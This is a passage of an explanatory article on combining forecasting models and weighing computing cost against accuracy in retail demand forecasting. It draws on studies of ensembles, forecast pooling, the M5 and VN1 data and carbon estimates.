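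$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as members join, but the first doesn't. With $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance, $\rho=0.8$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Error variance, $\rho=0.5$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

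In both rows, four members achieve three quarters of the possible reduction. Using 20 instead of four takes about five times as much fitting and adds another fifth of the possible reduction.

The row for 0.8 is the more realistic one. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) used 14 models to forecast the laboratory values, vital signs and treatments of intensive-care patients in five databases. The correlation between two models' errors averaged between 0.82 and 0.87. High correlations are unsurprising because every model misses the same unforeseeable events. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 50 years of research, adds that models usually share much of their data and method.

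### Weak and biased members

For squared errors, an exact identity shows what an average gains:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $f_i$ are the forecasts and $\bar f$ is their average. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. Suppose sales turn out to be 100 and the forecasts were 85 and 125. Their squared errors are 225 and 625, or 425 on average, and the disagreement is 400, so the average forecast of 105 has a squared error of 25. With forecasts of 115 and 125, the individual errors would be just as large, but the disagreement would be only 25. The average forecast would then have a squared error of 400, which is worse than the 225 of the better forecast.

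The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but it can easily be larger than that of the best member. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, work out when averaging improves accuracy for two models that each leave out a variable the other uses. If the two variables are unrelated, the average always beats the worse model. It also beats the better one unless the worse model's omission adds more than three times as much squared error as the better model's. They describe the benefit as "insurance" against getting the worst forecast.

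When errors are highly correlated, the forecasts must be much closer in accuracy for averaging to help. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them beats the better one only if the weaker one's error variance is less than 23% higher.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the members share. If only one member is biased, the effect on the average shrinks as the number of members grows. For example, suppose four forecasts have $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, and one of them is too high by 2 on average. The combined forecast is then too high by 0.5 on average, which raises its expected squared error from 0.85 to 1.10. A single unbiased forecast would do better, with an expected squared error of 1. With 20 members, the same bias adds only 0.01.

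One extreme forecast can distort the mean of many. If 18 models forecast sales of 100 and one forecasts 2,000, the mean is 200 but the median is 100. The median requires no more fitting than the mean. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that a median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts in the M4 competition.

### Forecast pooling

Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, treat selecting one model and averaging them all as the two ends of a scale. *Forecast pooling* lies between them and combines only the better candidates. Their rule for deciding how many to keep is to look for a sudden jump in the selection scores.

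1. Score every candidate and sort them from best to worst.
2. Calculate how much the score worsens from each candidate to the next, counting the step for the best candidate as zero.
3. Go down the list. At each candidate, take all the steps so far and calculate $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are their lower and upper quartiles. Box plots use the same formula to mark outliers.
4. Stop at the first candidate whose step reaches this threshold, and leave out that candidate and everything below it.

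Suppose six models have AICc scores of 400, 401, 401.8, 403, 404 and 412. The steps are 0, 1, 0.8, 1.2, 1 and 8. At the sixth model, the step of 8 exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so the rule keeps the first five.

Kourentzes and his co-authors tested the rule with all 30 exponential smoothing models on 2,426 series. These were 1,020 monthly series from M3, 323 monthly series on American inventories, 229 weekly series from a British maker of household products, and 854 daily series from an American supermarket chain. They forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 origins per series. The table shows mean absolute errors relative to those of the model with the best AICc, so values below 1 are improvements.

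| Models combined | Equal weights | AICc weights | Validation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one only | – | 1.000 | 1.006 |
| Best quarter | – | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Best half | – | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Up to the first jump | – | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| All 30 | 1.040 | 0.987 | 0.991 |

Averaging all 30 models with equal weights was 4% worse than selecting one. This is understandable because the pool includes seasonal models even for series without seasonality, and the 11 models that can divide by zero.

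Cutting the list at different points made almost no difference with AICc weights. These weights are proportional to $e^{-\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is a model's distance from the best AICc. In the example with six models, the best model gets 42% of the weight and the last gets 0.1%, so leaving out the last one changes almost nothing. Validation weights are proportional to one divided by the mean squared error on validation data. A model with twice the squared error of the best one still gets half as much weight as the best, so removing poor models helps more than it does with AICc weights.

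The jump rule was slightly less accurate than keeping the best quarter or half when the weights came from validation, but it doesn't require choosing a cut-off in advance. No choice was best on every dataset. On the M3 series, combining all 30 models with validation weights gave 0.955, better than the jump rule's 0.967, but the jump rule did better on the other three datasets.

These are gains of 1% to 2% over selecting a single model. Ranking the candidates requires fitting all 30, so pooling saves computing only if the retailer keeps the same few models for several months and refits just those.

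### What an ensemble costs

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose forecasts are combined. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2026; first released in 2025) measures how much ensembles add to accuracy and computing time. It uses the Walmart and VN1 sales data and the ten global models from Zanotti's work on retraining in section 2, though Zanotti ran only eight of them on the Walmart data. For each dataset, Zanotti built eight ensembles with equal weights: the two, three, four and five most accurate models, and the two, three, four and five fastest.

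The table compares some of these with the most accurate single model on each dataset, which was XGBoost (a tree-based method) on Walmart and a simple neural network on VN1. The point error is similar to MASE but uses squared errors, and the range error measures the accuracy of forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. Lower is better for both. The times are for a year of forecasts with weekly retraining.

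| Data | Models | Point error | Range error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | XGBoost alone | 0.739 | 0.246 | 15,417 |
| Walmart | Two most accurate | 0.741 | 0.244 | 59,846 |
| Walmart | Four most accurate | 0.743 | 0.241 | 92,445 |
| Walmart | Two fastest | 0.798 | 0.257 | 21,797 |
| Walmart | Four fastest | 0.751 | 0.242 | 54,797 |
| VN1 | Neural network alone | 1.554 | 0.806 | 962 |
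| VN1 | Two most accurate | 1.478 | 0.826 | 2,205 |
| VN1 | Four most accurate | 1.530 | 0.926 | 28,318 |

An ensemble's computing time is the sum of its members' times. On the Walmart data, no ensemble beat XGBoost on point error. The ensemble that best forecast the range of outcomes improved the range error by 2% but took six times as long. On VN1, combining two neural networks cut the point error by 5%, but took 2.3 times as long and made the range error 2.5% worse.

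Zanotti concludes that ensembles consistently improve on most single models. This is a weaker claim than beating the best one, but it may be more useful to a retailer that doesn't know in advance which model will be best. The five most accurate models on the Walmart data had an average point error of 0.771, while their ensemble had an error of 0.748. Picking one of the five at random would therefore have given an error 3% higher, on average, than combining them. However, the five were chosen using their errors in the test year, so a retailer choosing from past data might pick a weaker group.

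Retraining less often reduced the cost with little effect on point forecasts. Ensembles of the most accurate models stayed about as accurate at every retraining interval. Ensembles of the fastest models lost less than 2% in accuracy on the Walmart data and less than 3% on VN1, even with no retraining for a year. Forecasts of the range of outcomes lost more accuracy on the Walmart data, up to 4% for the ensembles of accurate models. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that an average ensemble would cost about $2.25 million with weekly retraining and $500,000 with none. Even without retraining, the ensemble would cost about twice as much as an average single model.

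On VN1, accurate ensembles reduced the error with a modest increase in computing time, which Zanotti considers justified. On the Walmart data, ensembles barely improved on the best single model and took much more computing time, so Zanotti prefers ensembles of fast models there. Zanotti generally advises retraining about once a month, combining only two or three models, and avoiding slow ones. On VN1, for example, adding a random forest to the three most accurate models multiplied the computing time by eight and slightly raised the error.

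The case for fast ensembles is weaker than Zanotti suggests. On the Walmart data, the two fastest models together took 41% longer than XGBoost alone and had an 8% higher point error. On VN1, the published errors of the fast ensembles are higher than the average of their members' errors. This is impossible for an average of forecasts on these measures, so those figures probably contain a mistake.

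### Why estimated weights bring the risk back

Giving better models more weight sounds like an obvious improvement. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the weight on the first that minimises the error variance of the combination is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The shop doesn't know these variances and has to estimate them from past errors. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.1 and the correlation is 0.8. Equal weights then give an error variance of 0.993. The best weights, 73% and 27%, reduce that by 2.5%, to 0.968. If the shop mixes up the two forecasts and reverses these weights, the variance is 1.066, which is 7.4% higher than with equal weights. With 12 months of independent errors, the weaker forecast would look like the better one, and so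 get the larger weight, about 30% of the time.

This is another form of selection loss. Selecting one model means giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, based on noisy scores. Estimated weights are less extreme, but they depend on the same scores, and the software searches every possible mixture of the candidates. The optimal weights for 15 models also depend on 15 variances and 105 covariances, which the shop has to estimate from 12 months of errors.

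Researchers call the frequent success of equal weights over estimated ones the *forecast combination puzzle*. The advantage of equal weights seems to shrink when there is plenty of data. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 ways of combining 11 models on 50 datasets with 90,000 series in total. Relative to taking the median forecast, linear combinations with learned weights lowered MASE by 2.5%, while choosing the single best model raised it by 2.6%. More flexible, nonlinear combinations raised it by 3.3%.

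The comparison is somewhat biased towards learned weights because Bosch and colleagues represented each type of method by the version that did best on the test data, and they had 18 linear versions to choose from but only two simple averages. Learning the weights typically added about five seconds per dataset, but that leaves out the computing needed to produce the validation forecasts, for which the main experiment had to train every model five times.

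Restricting the weights reduces the risk. In the intensive-care study, Fracarolli and Riezler found that fitted weights beat simple averaging only when they were constrained. Their chosen method required non-negative weights that added up to one. It also pulled the weights for rarely measured variables towards a fixed pattern, in which the best five models get weights in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The method lowered the mean squared error by 8.7% compared with the best single model. The fixed pattern alone lowered it by 7.2%, and choosing the best model for each variable lowered it by 3.8%.

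## Weighing the cost of the search against the gain in accuracy

Our retailer has to decide how many models to fit, whether it then selects one or combines several. If a larger pool takes longer to fit and forecasts no better, the smaller pool is the clear choice. If the larger pool forecasts slightly better, the retailer has to work out how much more computing that pool takes and whether the gain in accuracy justifies it.

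### Measures of effort

The number of candidate models is the same on every computer, but it doesn't measure how long each model takes. In the experiment on 50,045 monthly series, a pool of 12 exponential smoothing models took longer than a pool of 15.

Running time in seconds reflects these differences but also depends on the machine and the software. Petropoulos and colleagues ran their models in R on one six-core desktop. They acknowledge that C++ or Python could be faster, but expect the relative differences between pools to stay about the same. That is doubtful for the 19-model pool, because much of its extra time is spent simulating prediction intervals. Simulating the intervals faster, or skipping them, would narrow the gap.

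Processor-hours also account for how many cores shared the work, which a time in seconds does not. In the VN1 sales competition described in Foresight, the second-placed entrant reported 130 minutes of computing on an Apple chip with ten cores. The third-placed entrant reported 3,010 minutes on a cloud machine with 96 virtual processors. The third-placed entry therefore took 23 times as many minutes, but about 220 times as many processor-hours if both machines were fully busy. This comparison is still rough, because a fast core does more work in an hour than a slow one.

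The costs of processors, memory and graphics cards can be added up in money, but a computing bill leaves out the cost of people's work. In *The Trade-offs Between Forecasting Performance and Computational Cost*, Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025) list other costs of a forecast, including collecting data, developing models, building them into company systems and adjusting the results by hand. At $0.05 per processor-hour, the price that Petropoulos and colleagues use, the money spent on $60 worth of an analyst's time would buy 1,200 processor-hours. A search that needs an extra hour of an analyst's attention every month may therefore cost more in wages than in computing.

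A search's energy use and carbon emissions depend on the machine and the source of its electricity, so they can differ between data centres.

### The accuracy–cost frontier

One way to compare forecasting methods is to plot their errors against their computing effort, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) did in *Forecasting performance (sMAPE) versus computational complexity*. A method is on the *accuracy–cost frontier* if every other method that is at least as accurate takes longer. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy and computing effort can ignore methods that are not on the frontier.

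The table applies this to the monthly experiment. It includes the LightGBM model from section 2, whose time covers preparing the data, trying 240 combinations of settings, training and forecasting.

| Method | Seconds per series | MASE | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, $K=1$ | 0.027 | 0.962 | 8.969 |
| ARIMA, $K=2$ | 0.144 | 0.938 | 8.727 |
| Exponential smoothing, 8 models | 0.365 | 0.942 | 8.201 |
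| ARIMA, $K=3$ | 0.850 | 0.933 | 8.745 |
| ARIMA, $K=4$ | 4.281 | 0.931 | 8.762 |
| LightGBM | 7.724 | 0.921 | – |

LightGBM's error is 2.2% lower than that of the eight exponential smoothing models and 1.1% lower than that of ARIMA at $K=4$. The paper's text swaps these two margins. LightGBM took 21 times as long as exponential smoothing and 1.8 times as long as ARIMA.

For point forecasts, every method in the table is on the frontier except exponential smoothing, which is slower and less accurate than ARIMA at $K=2$. For prediction intervals, exponential smoothing is on the frontier and has the best score. LightGBM has no interval score because it produces only point forecasts in its usual form. The times for the other methods include the time to compute intervals.

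LightGBM's position also depends on how often the retailer repeats the search for settings. Only about 1% of the trees grown in the search used the selected settings, although those trees were larger than average. Retraining the model with the same settings might take only a few tenths of a second per series. ARIMA would also be much faster if the retailer kept each series' orders and only refitted the coefficients.

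The search chose the largest value it tried for three of LightGBM's four settings: 5,000 trees, 1,024 leaves per tree and at least 128 observations per leaf. A search over fewer small values and some larger ones might therefore have found a more accurate model.

### The best result for each budget

A related curve shows the best score anyone achieved within a given time. The table gives this curve for VN1, using the times and scores that Foresight lists for the top 20 entries. The score is the absolute error plus the overall bias, both as percentages of sales, and lower is better. The times include tuning.

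| Time budget | Best score |
|---|---|
| Almost none (repeat the last value) | 50.7% |
| 30 minutes | 50.6% |
| 1 hour | 49.9% |
| 2 hours | 49.6% |
| 3 hours | 46.6% |
| 5 hours | 46.4% |
| 200 hours | 46.4% |

Nobody who used more than five hours beat the winners, and the longest run, at 180 hours, scored 50.5%. These results come from different entrants, so they don't show what one forecaster would gain by running the same program for longer. The large improvement between two and three hours comes from two entrants who took 125 and 130 minutes and scored 48.1% and 46.6%. Five minutes of computing can't explain that difference, so it must come from their choice of models and inputs, or from luck. The entrants also used different machines, and the list leaves out anyone who computed for days and finished outside the top 20.

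### A penalty for each added model

A frontier still leaves several methods to choose from. A forecaster can settle the choice by adding a penalty for effort to the error and picking the method with the lowest total:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{effort}$$

$\lambda$ is how much accuracy the forecaster would give up to save one unit of effort. When $\lambda$ is 0.001 MASE per second, LightGBM is the best method in the table of monthly results, with a total of 0.929. When $\lambda$ is 0.004, its total rises to 0.952 and ARIMA at $K=3$ is best, with 0.936.

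No value of $\lambda$ makes $K=4$ the best choice, even though it is on the frontier. Moving from $K=3$ to $K=4$ takes 1.7 seconds for each 0.001 of improvement, while moving from $K=4$ to LightGBM takes only 0.34 seconds. Anyone willing to spend the time on the first step should also take the second, unless they need prediction intervals.

Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand forecasting*, used a penalty of this kind to forecast monthly orders for a German maker of premium cars. They had 4,386 series, one for each product type in each market, and trained LightGBM models on groups of similar series. Grouping by market required 23 models, and grouping by body type eight. They chose among ten groupings and the option of forecasting each series separately.

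1. Measure the validation error for each series under each grouping.
2. Give each grouping a cost that rises with the number of models it needs and with how unevenly it divides the data.
3. For a given $\lambda$, find the groupings that minimise the total error plus $\lambda$ times the total cost.
4. Repeat this for ten values of $\lambda$ and plot the error against the number of groupings in use.
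5. Choose the value at the bend in the curve, after which further groupings improve accuracy only slightly.

The bend was at $\lambda=35$, with five groupings. The researchers kept three of them for their final forecasts: body type, market, and clusters of similar markets. By the published counts, these three require 36 models, while a fixed set of groupings based on the company's market and product hierarchy requires 129. Each group needs separate models for different horizons and percentiles, which multiplies both counts by the same factor. The chosen groupings still had an 11% lower error, at 0.418 compared with 0.469.

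This supports choosing groupings by validation, but the penalty is harder to assess. The published penalties don't match the formula given for them. Under the formula, the penalty for grouping by market should be about 11 times the penalty for grouping by market maturity, which needs only two models, but the listed figure is only 1.8 times as high. Deciding where a curve bends is also partly a matter of judgement. Some options were also left out of the comparison. The manufacturer ruled out a grouping with 391 models as too complex to train, so nobody knows whether it would have been more accurate.

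A forecaster can sometimes tell in advance that more computing won't improve accuracy enough to be worthwhile. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) forecast products that sell only now and then, using five public datasets with over 19,000 series. Their method combines each product's own history with an average over a group of products. Before fitting finer groups, they check whether products differ by more than the noise in their short histories would produce. On four datasets, the check indicated that finer groups could reduce the error by at most 0.6%, and the actual gains were no larger. On the fifth, finer groups could have reduced the error by up to 2%, but their search didn't find that gain. The method's error stayed within about 3% of that of a specialised model fitted to each series, and it used a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing.

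### Forecast value added

Businesses often review forecasting one step at a time. *Forecast value added*, a measure that Michael Gilliland promoted, is the percentage by which each step improves accuracy over the simpler process before it. A step that doesn't improve accuracy is a candidate for removal.

Petropoulos and colleagues compare this percentage with the change in computing time. The table shows their results for ARIMA. The last two columns convert the times into extra seconds and extra cost at $0.05 per processor-hour.

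| Step | Forecast value added | Increase in time | Extra seconds per series | Extra cost per million series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ to $K=2$ | 2.5% | 433% | 0.117 | $1.63 |
| $K=2$ to $K=3$ | 0.5% | 490% | 0.706 | $9.81 |
| $K=3$ to $K=4$ | 0.1% | 404% | 3.431 | $47.65 |
| $K=4$ to $K=5$ | 0.0% | 275% | 11.784 | $163.67 |

Going from $K=3$ to $K=4$ improves accuracy by 0.1%, or 0.2% if calculated from the rounded errors, and takes five times as long. For our retailer, with its million series, the extra time would cost only $48 a month. Going from $K=1$ to $K=2$ increases the time by a slightly larger percentage but costs less than $2.

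Whether $K=4$ is a good investment depends on what the computing costs and what the added accuracy is worth, and percentages show neither. A 0.1% improvement justifies $K=4$ if it saves the retailer $500 a month in unsold stock, but not if it saves $5.

For exponential smoothing there is nothing to weigh, because the eight-model pool was both the fastest of the five and the most accurate.

### The Walmart comparison

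Petropoulos and colleagues also tested the smaller pool on Walmart's daily sales from the M5 competition, and there the larger pool was slightly more accurate. They used 28,298 series, each for one product in one store, with at least two years of history. They forecast 28 days ahead from 13 successive starting points, covering a year in total.

Most of these series contain days without sales, so only the six fully additive exponential smoothing models can be used for them. The reduced pool includes four of these models, leaving out the two with undamped trends.

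The third method was a simplified version of the M5 competition's winning entry, with 110 LightGBM models. Ten of the models cover one store each, 30 cover one product category each within a store, and 70 cover one department each within a store. The final forecast for a product is the average of the forecasts from the three models that apply to it.

The error measure was RMSSE, which Nahrendorf and colleagues also used. It is calculated by dividing the forecasts' mean squared error by the mean squared error of repeating the previous value in the earlier data, then taking the square root. Squared errors suit these series better than absolute errors. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error, but a store that relied on it would never restock.

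The last two columns scale the times up to a billion series, based on 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores.

| Method | RMSSE | Seconds per series | Processor-hours per billion | Cost per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, 6 models | 0.713 | 0.603 | 167,500 | $8,400 |
| Exponential smoothing, 4 models | 0.714 | 0.416 | 115,600 | $5,800 |
| LightGBM | 0.717 | 0.710 | 197,200 | $9,850 |

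LightGBM did worst here, although the competition's winning entry was about 3% more accurate than exponential smoothing for single products in single stores. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. They left out half of the winner's models to save time, used different exponential smoothing software, and tested over 13 periods instead of one. They also gave every series equal weight, whereas the competition gave more weight to products with higher sales. Their comparison doesn't cover forecasts for whole stores or states. Across all levels of the competition, the winner was 22.4% more accurate than exponential smoothing.

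The smaller exponential smoothing pool saves $2,600 each time Walmart makes a billion forecasts. That comes to $135,200 a year with weekly forecasts and $949,000 with daily ones. Using the smaller pool instead of LightGBM would save $210,600 a year with weekly forecasts and about $1.5 million with daily ones.

### When the larger search pays

The smaller pool saves $2,600 per billion forecasts, or $2.60 per million. The six-model pool has a 0.14% lower error, so it is the better choice if that improvement is worth more than $2.60 per million forecasts.

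In general, a larger search has a net benefit when

$$v\,g > c\,\Delta T$$

Here $g$ is the percentage improvement in accuracy, $v$ is the value of a 1% improvement over a million forecasts, $\Delta T$ is the number of extra processor-hours per million forecasts, and $c$ is the price of a processor-hour. For the Walmart pools, $\Delta T$ is 52 and $g$ is 0.14, so the larger pool pays if $v$ is more than about $19. For the step from $K=3$ to $K=4$ in ARIMA, the threshold for $v$ is between $220 and $480, depending on how the improvement is rounded.

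The errors for the Walmart pools, 0.713 and 0.714, are also rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.002, an improvement of at most 0.28%. To apply the rule, a retailer would need the errors to more decimal places and a test of whether the difference persists in another year.

If $g$ is negative, the choice doesn't depend on how highly a retailer values accuracy. In the ARIMA experiment, going from $K=4$ to $K=8$ would cost an extra $3,487 per million series and make the forecasts less accurate, so $K=4$ is the better choice.

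A deadline can also limit the choice of pool. If Walmart had eight hours each night to make a billion forecasts, it would need about 20,900 cores for the six-model pool and 14,400 for the four-model one. A company with only 15,000 cores would have to use the smaller pool or forecast some products less often, even if the larger pool were worth the money. Simplicity can also be valuable in itself. Forecasters at the American retailer Target have argued for accepting slightly less accurate forecasts in exchange for lower computing costs and models that are easier to explain.

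### What better accuracy is worth to a retailer

The hardest number to find is $v$. One source of value is *safety stock*, the extra stock that a shop holds in case sales exceed the forecast. Suppose our retailer holds $20 of safety stock for each of its million series, and holding stock costs 20% of its value a year. If safety stock falls in proportion to the forecast error, an improvement of 0.14% removes $28,000 of stock and saves $5,600 a year. With weekly forecasts, the larger exponential smoothing pool costs an extra $135 a year, so it would pay for itself even if safety stock fell by only a fortieth as much.

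The stock figures are invented, but they illustrate how little this computing costs compared with the goods it helps to manage. A small gain in accuracy may not lead to better stock decisions, though. If a shop orders a product in cases of 12, changing the forecast from 30.0 to 30.1 units will usually lead to the same order. Any saving has to come from the few products whose orders change.

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, used the M5 data to examine how forecast accuracy relates to the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. They caution that the link "may often be weak" and depends on the product, the reordering rule and the costs involved. An article in the trade publication Demand Planning, which simulated purchasing decisions for the M5 forecasts, also reports a gap between a forecast's accuracy and its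 economic value.

Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, ran another simulation with M5 data and found that better accuracy generally did lower stock costs, but that improving the reordering rule could lower them even more. A retailer with a poor reordering rule should therefore probably improve it before paying for a wider search.

A retailer could also use stock costs in its forecasting. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, combine the aims of meeting demand and avoiding excess stock in one cost function, and use it to set the parameters of forecasting models. If a retailer ranked its candidate models by such a function, measured in dollars, it could use the scores to calculate the gain from searching a larger pool. That estimate would still be optimistic unless the retailer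 measured the gain on data that the search hadn't used. Simulating stock for every candidate would also take more computing.

### The carbon estimate

Petropoulos and colleagues also estimate how much carbon a smaller pool would save. They repeated the monthly experiment on a Google cloud machine, once with all 19 exponential smoothing models and once with eight. The emissions that Google reported were 0.371 kg lower for the smaller pool. They scaled this up to 40 billion series with new forecasts every day:

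$$0.371\ \text{kg} \times \frac{40{,}000{,}000{,}000}{50{,}045} \times 365 \approx 108{,}000\ \text{tonnes a year}$$

By the researchers' calculation, this equals the yearly emissions of 89,000 cars, or the carbon dioxide that 3.2 million trees absorb in a year. The figure of 40 billion series is based on Walmart's online shop, with 100 million products and 40,000 American postcodes. The researchers assume that 1% of the 4 trillion combinations of product and postcode need regular forecasts.

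The comparison with 19 models overstates the saving for most users, because R's default pool has 15 models and only six of them can be used for series with zeros. The table shows the adjusted estimate, which assumes that emissions are proportional to the computing times measured on the desktop.

| Comparison | Seconds saved per series | Tonnes saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models against 8 (published estimate) | 0.903 | 108,000 |
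| 15 models against 8 (R's default) | 0.432 | 52,000 |
| 6 models against 4 (series with zeros) | 0.187 | 22,000 |

A retailer is also unlikely to need to search again for every series every day. If it searched every four weeks and only refitted the chosen models in between, the last figure would fall to about 800 tonnes. The evidence in section 2 that searching less often does little harm comes mainly from monthly data, but searching every day is an extreme baseline.

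Including carbon in the net-benefit rule would rarely change the decision. If the cloud machine was about as fast as the desktop, the smaller pool saved 12.6 processor-hours and 0.371 kg of emissions, or about 30 grams per processor-hour. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, this adds 0.3 cents to the 5-cent cost of a processor-hour. The extra cost of the larger Walmart pool would rise from $2.60 to about $2.75 per million forecasts.

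### Combining the savings

Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025) bring together three ways to reduce computing: fitting fewer models, searching less thoroughly for each model's parameters, and updating less often. They argue that forecasters should judge a forecast by the computing it requires as well as its error. They also suggest that the three reductions could multiply, but point out that nobody has tested them together.

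Even if the percentages multiply, each saving leaves less computing for the next one to reduce. The retailer in section 2 needed 2,500 processor-hours a year to search 15 models every month. Switching to eight models would save about 1,350 of them. If it already searched only every four months, its total would be 750 hours, and the switch would save about 340, or $17 a year at $0.05 an hour. These savings matter to a company with billions of series, but for a retailer with a million, an analyst's time to change the system could easily cost more.

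According to the article, the smaller pool could also save a large online retailer about $1,000,000 a year and as much carbon as 3.2 million trees absorb. Petropoulos repeats both figures in the summary for the University of Bath. They shouldn't be presented together, because the money figure is for a billion series and compares six models with four, while the carbon figure is for 40 billion series and compares 19 models with eight. For the billion series behind the money figure, the carbon saving would be about 560 tonnes, or what 17,000 trees absorb.

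### Whether cheaper computing settles the matter

Petropoulos and colleagues raise an objection to their own case for small pools. Computing has become cheaper for decades as manufacturers have fitted more transistors on each chip, a trend known as Moore's law. If that continues, a larger pool might soon cost too little extra to matter.

They reply that the trend has slowed considerably. They cite the economist Kenneth Flamm, who argued in 2020 that the cost and energy use of cloud computing would probably now rise with its scale unless software keeps improving significantly. Companies may also use cheaper computing to forecast more products and to forecast more often, so the total bill might not fall.

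The price of computing matters little for the choice between the two Walmart pools. Halving it would reduce the extra cost of the larger pool from $2.60 to $1.30 per million forecasts, which would change few retailers' decisions. The price matters more for slow methods. Zanotti estimated that ensembles retrained weekly would cost a retailer of Walmart's size around $2.25 million. At a tenth of the price, they would be much easier to justify.

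Where a larger pool makes the forecasts worse, cheaper computing doesn't help.
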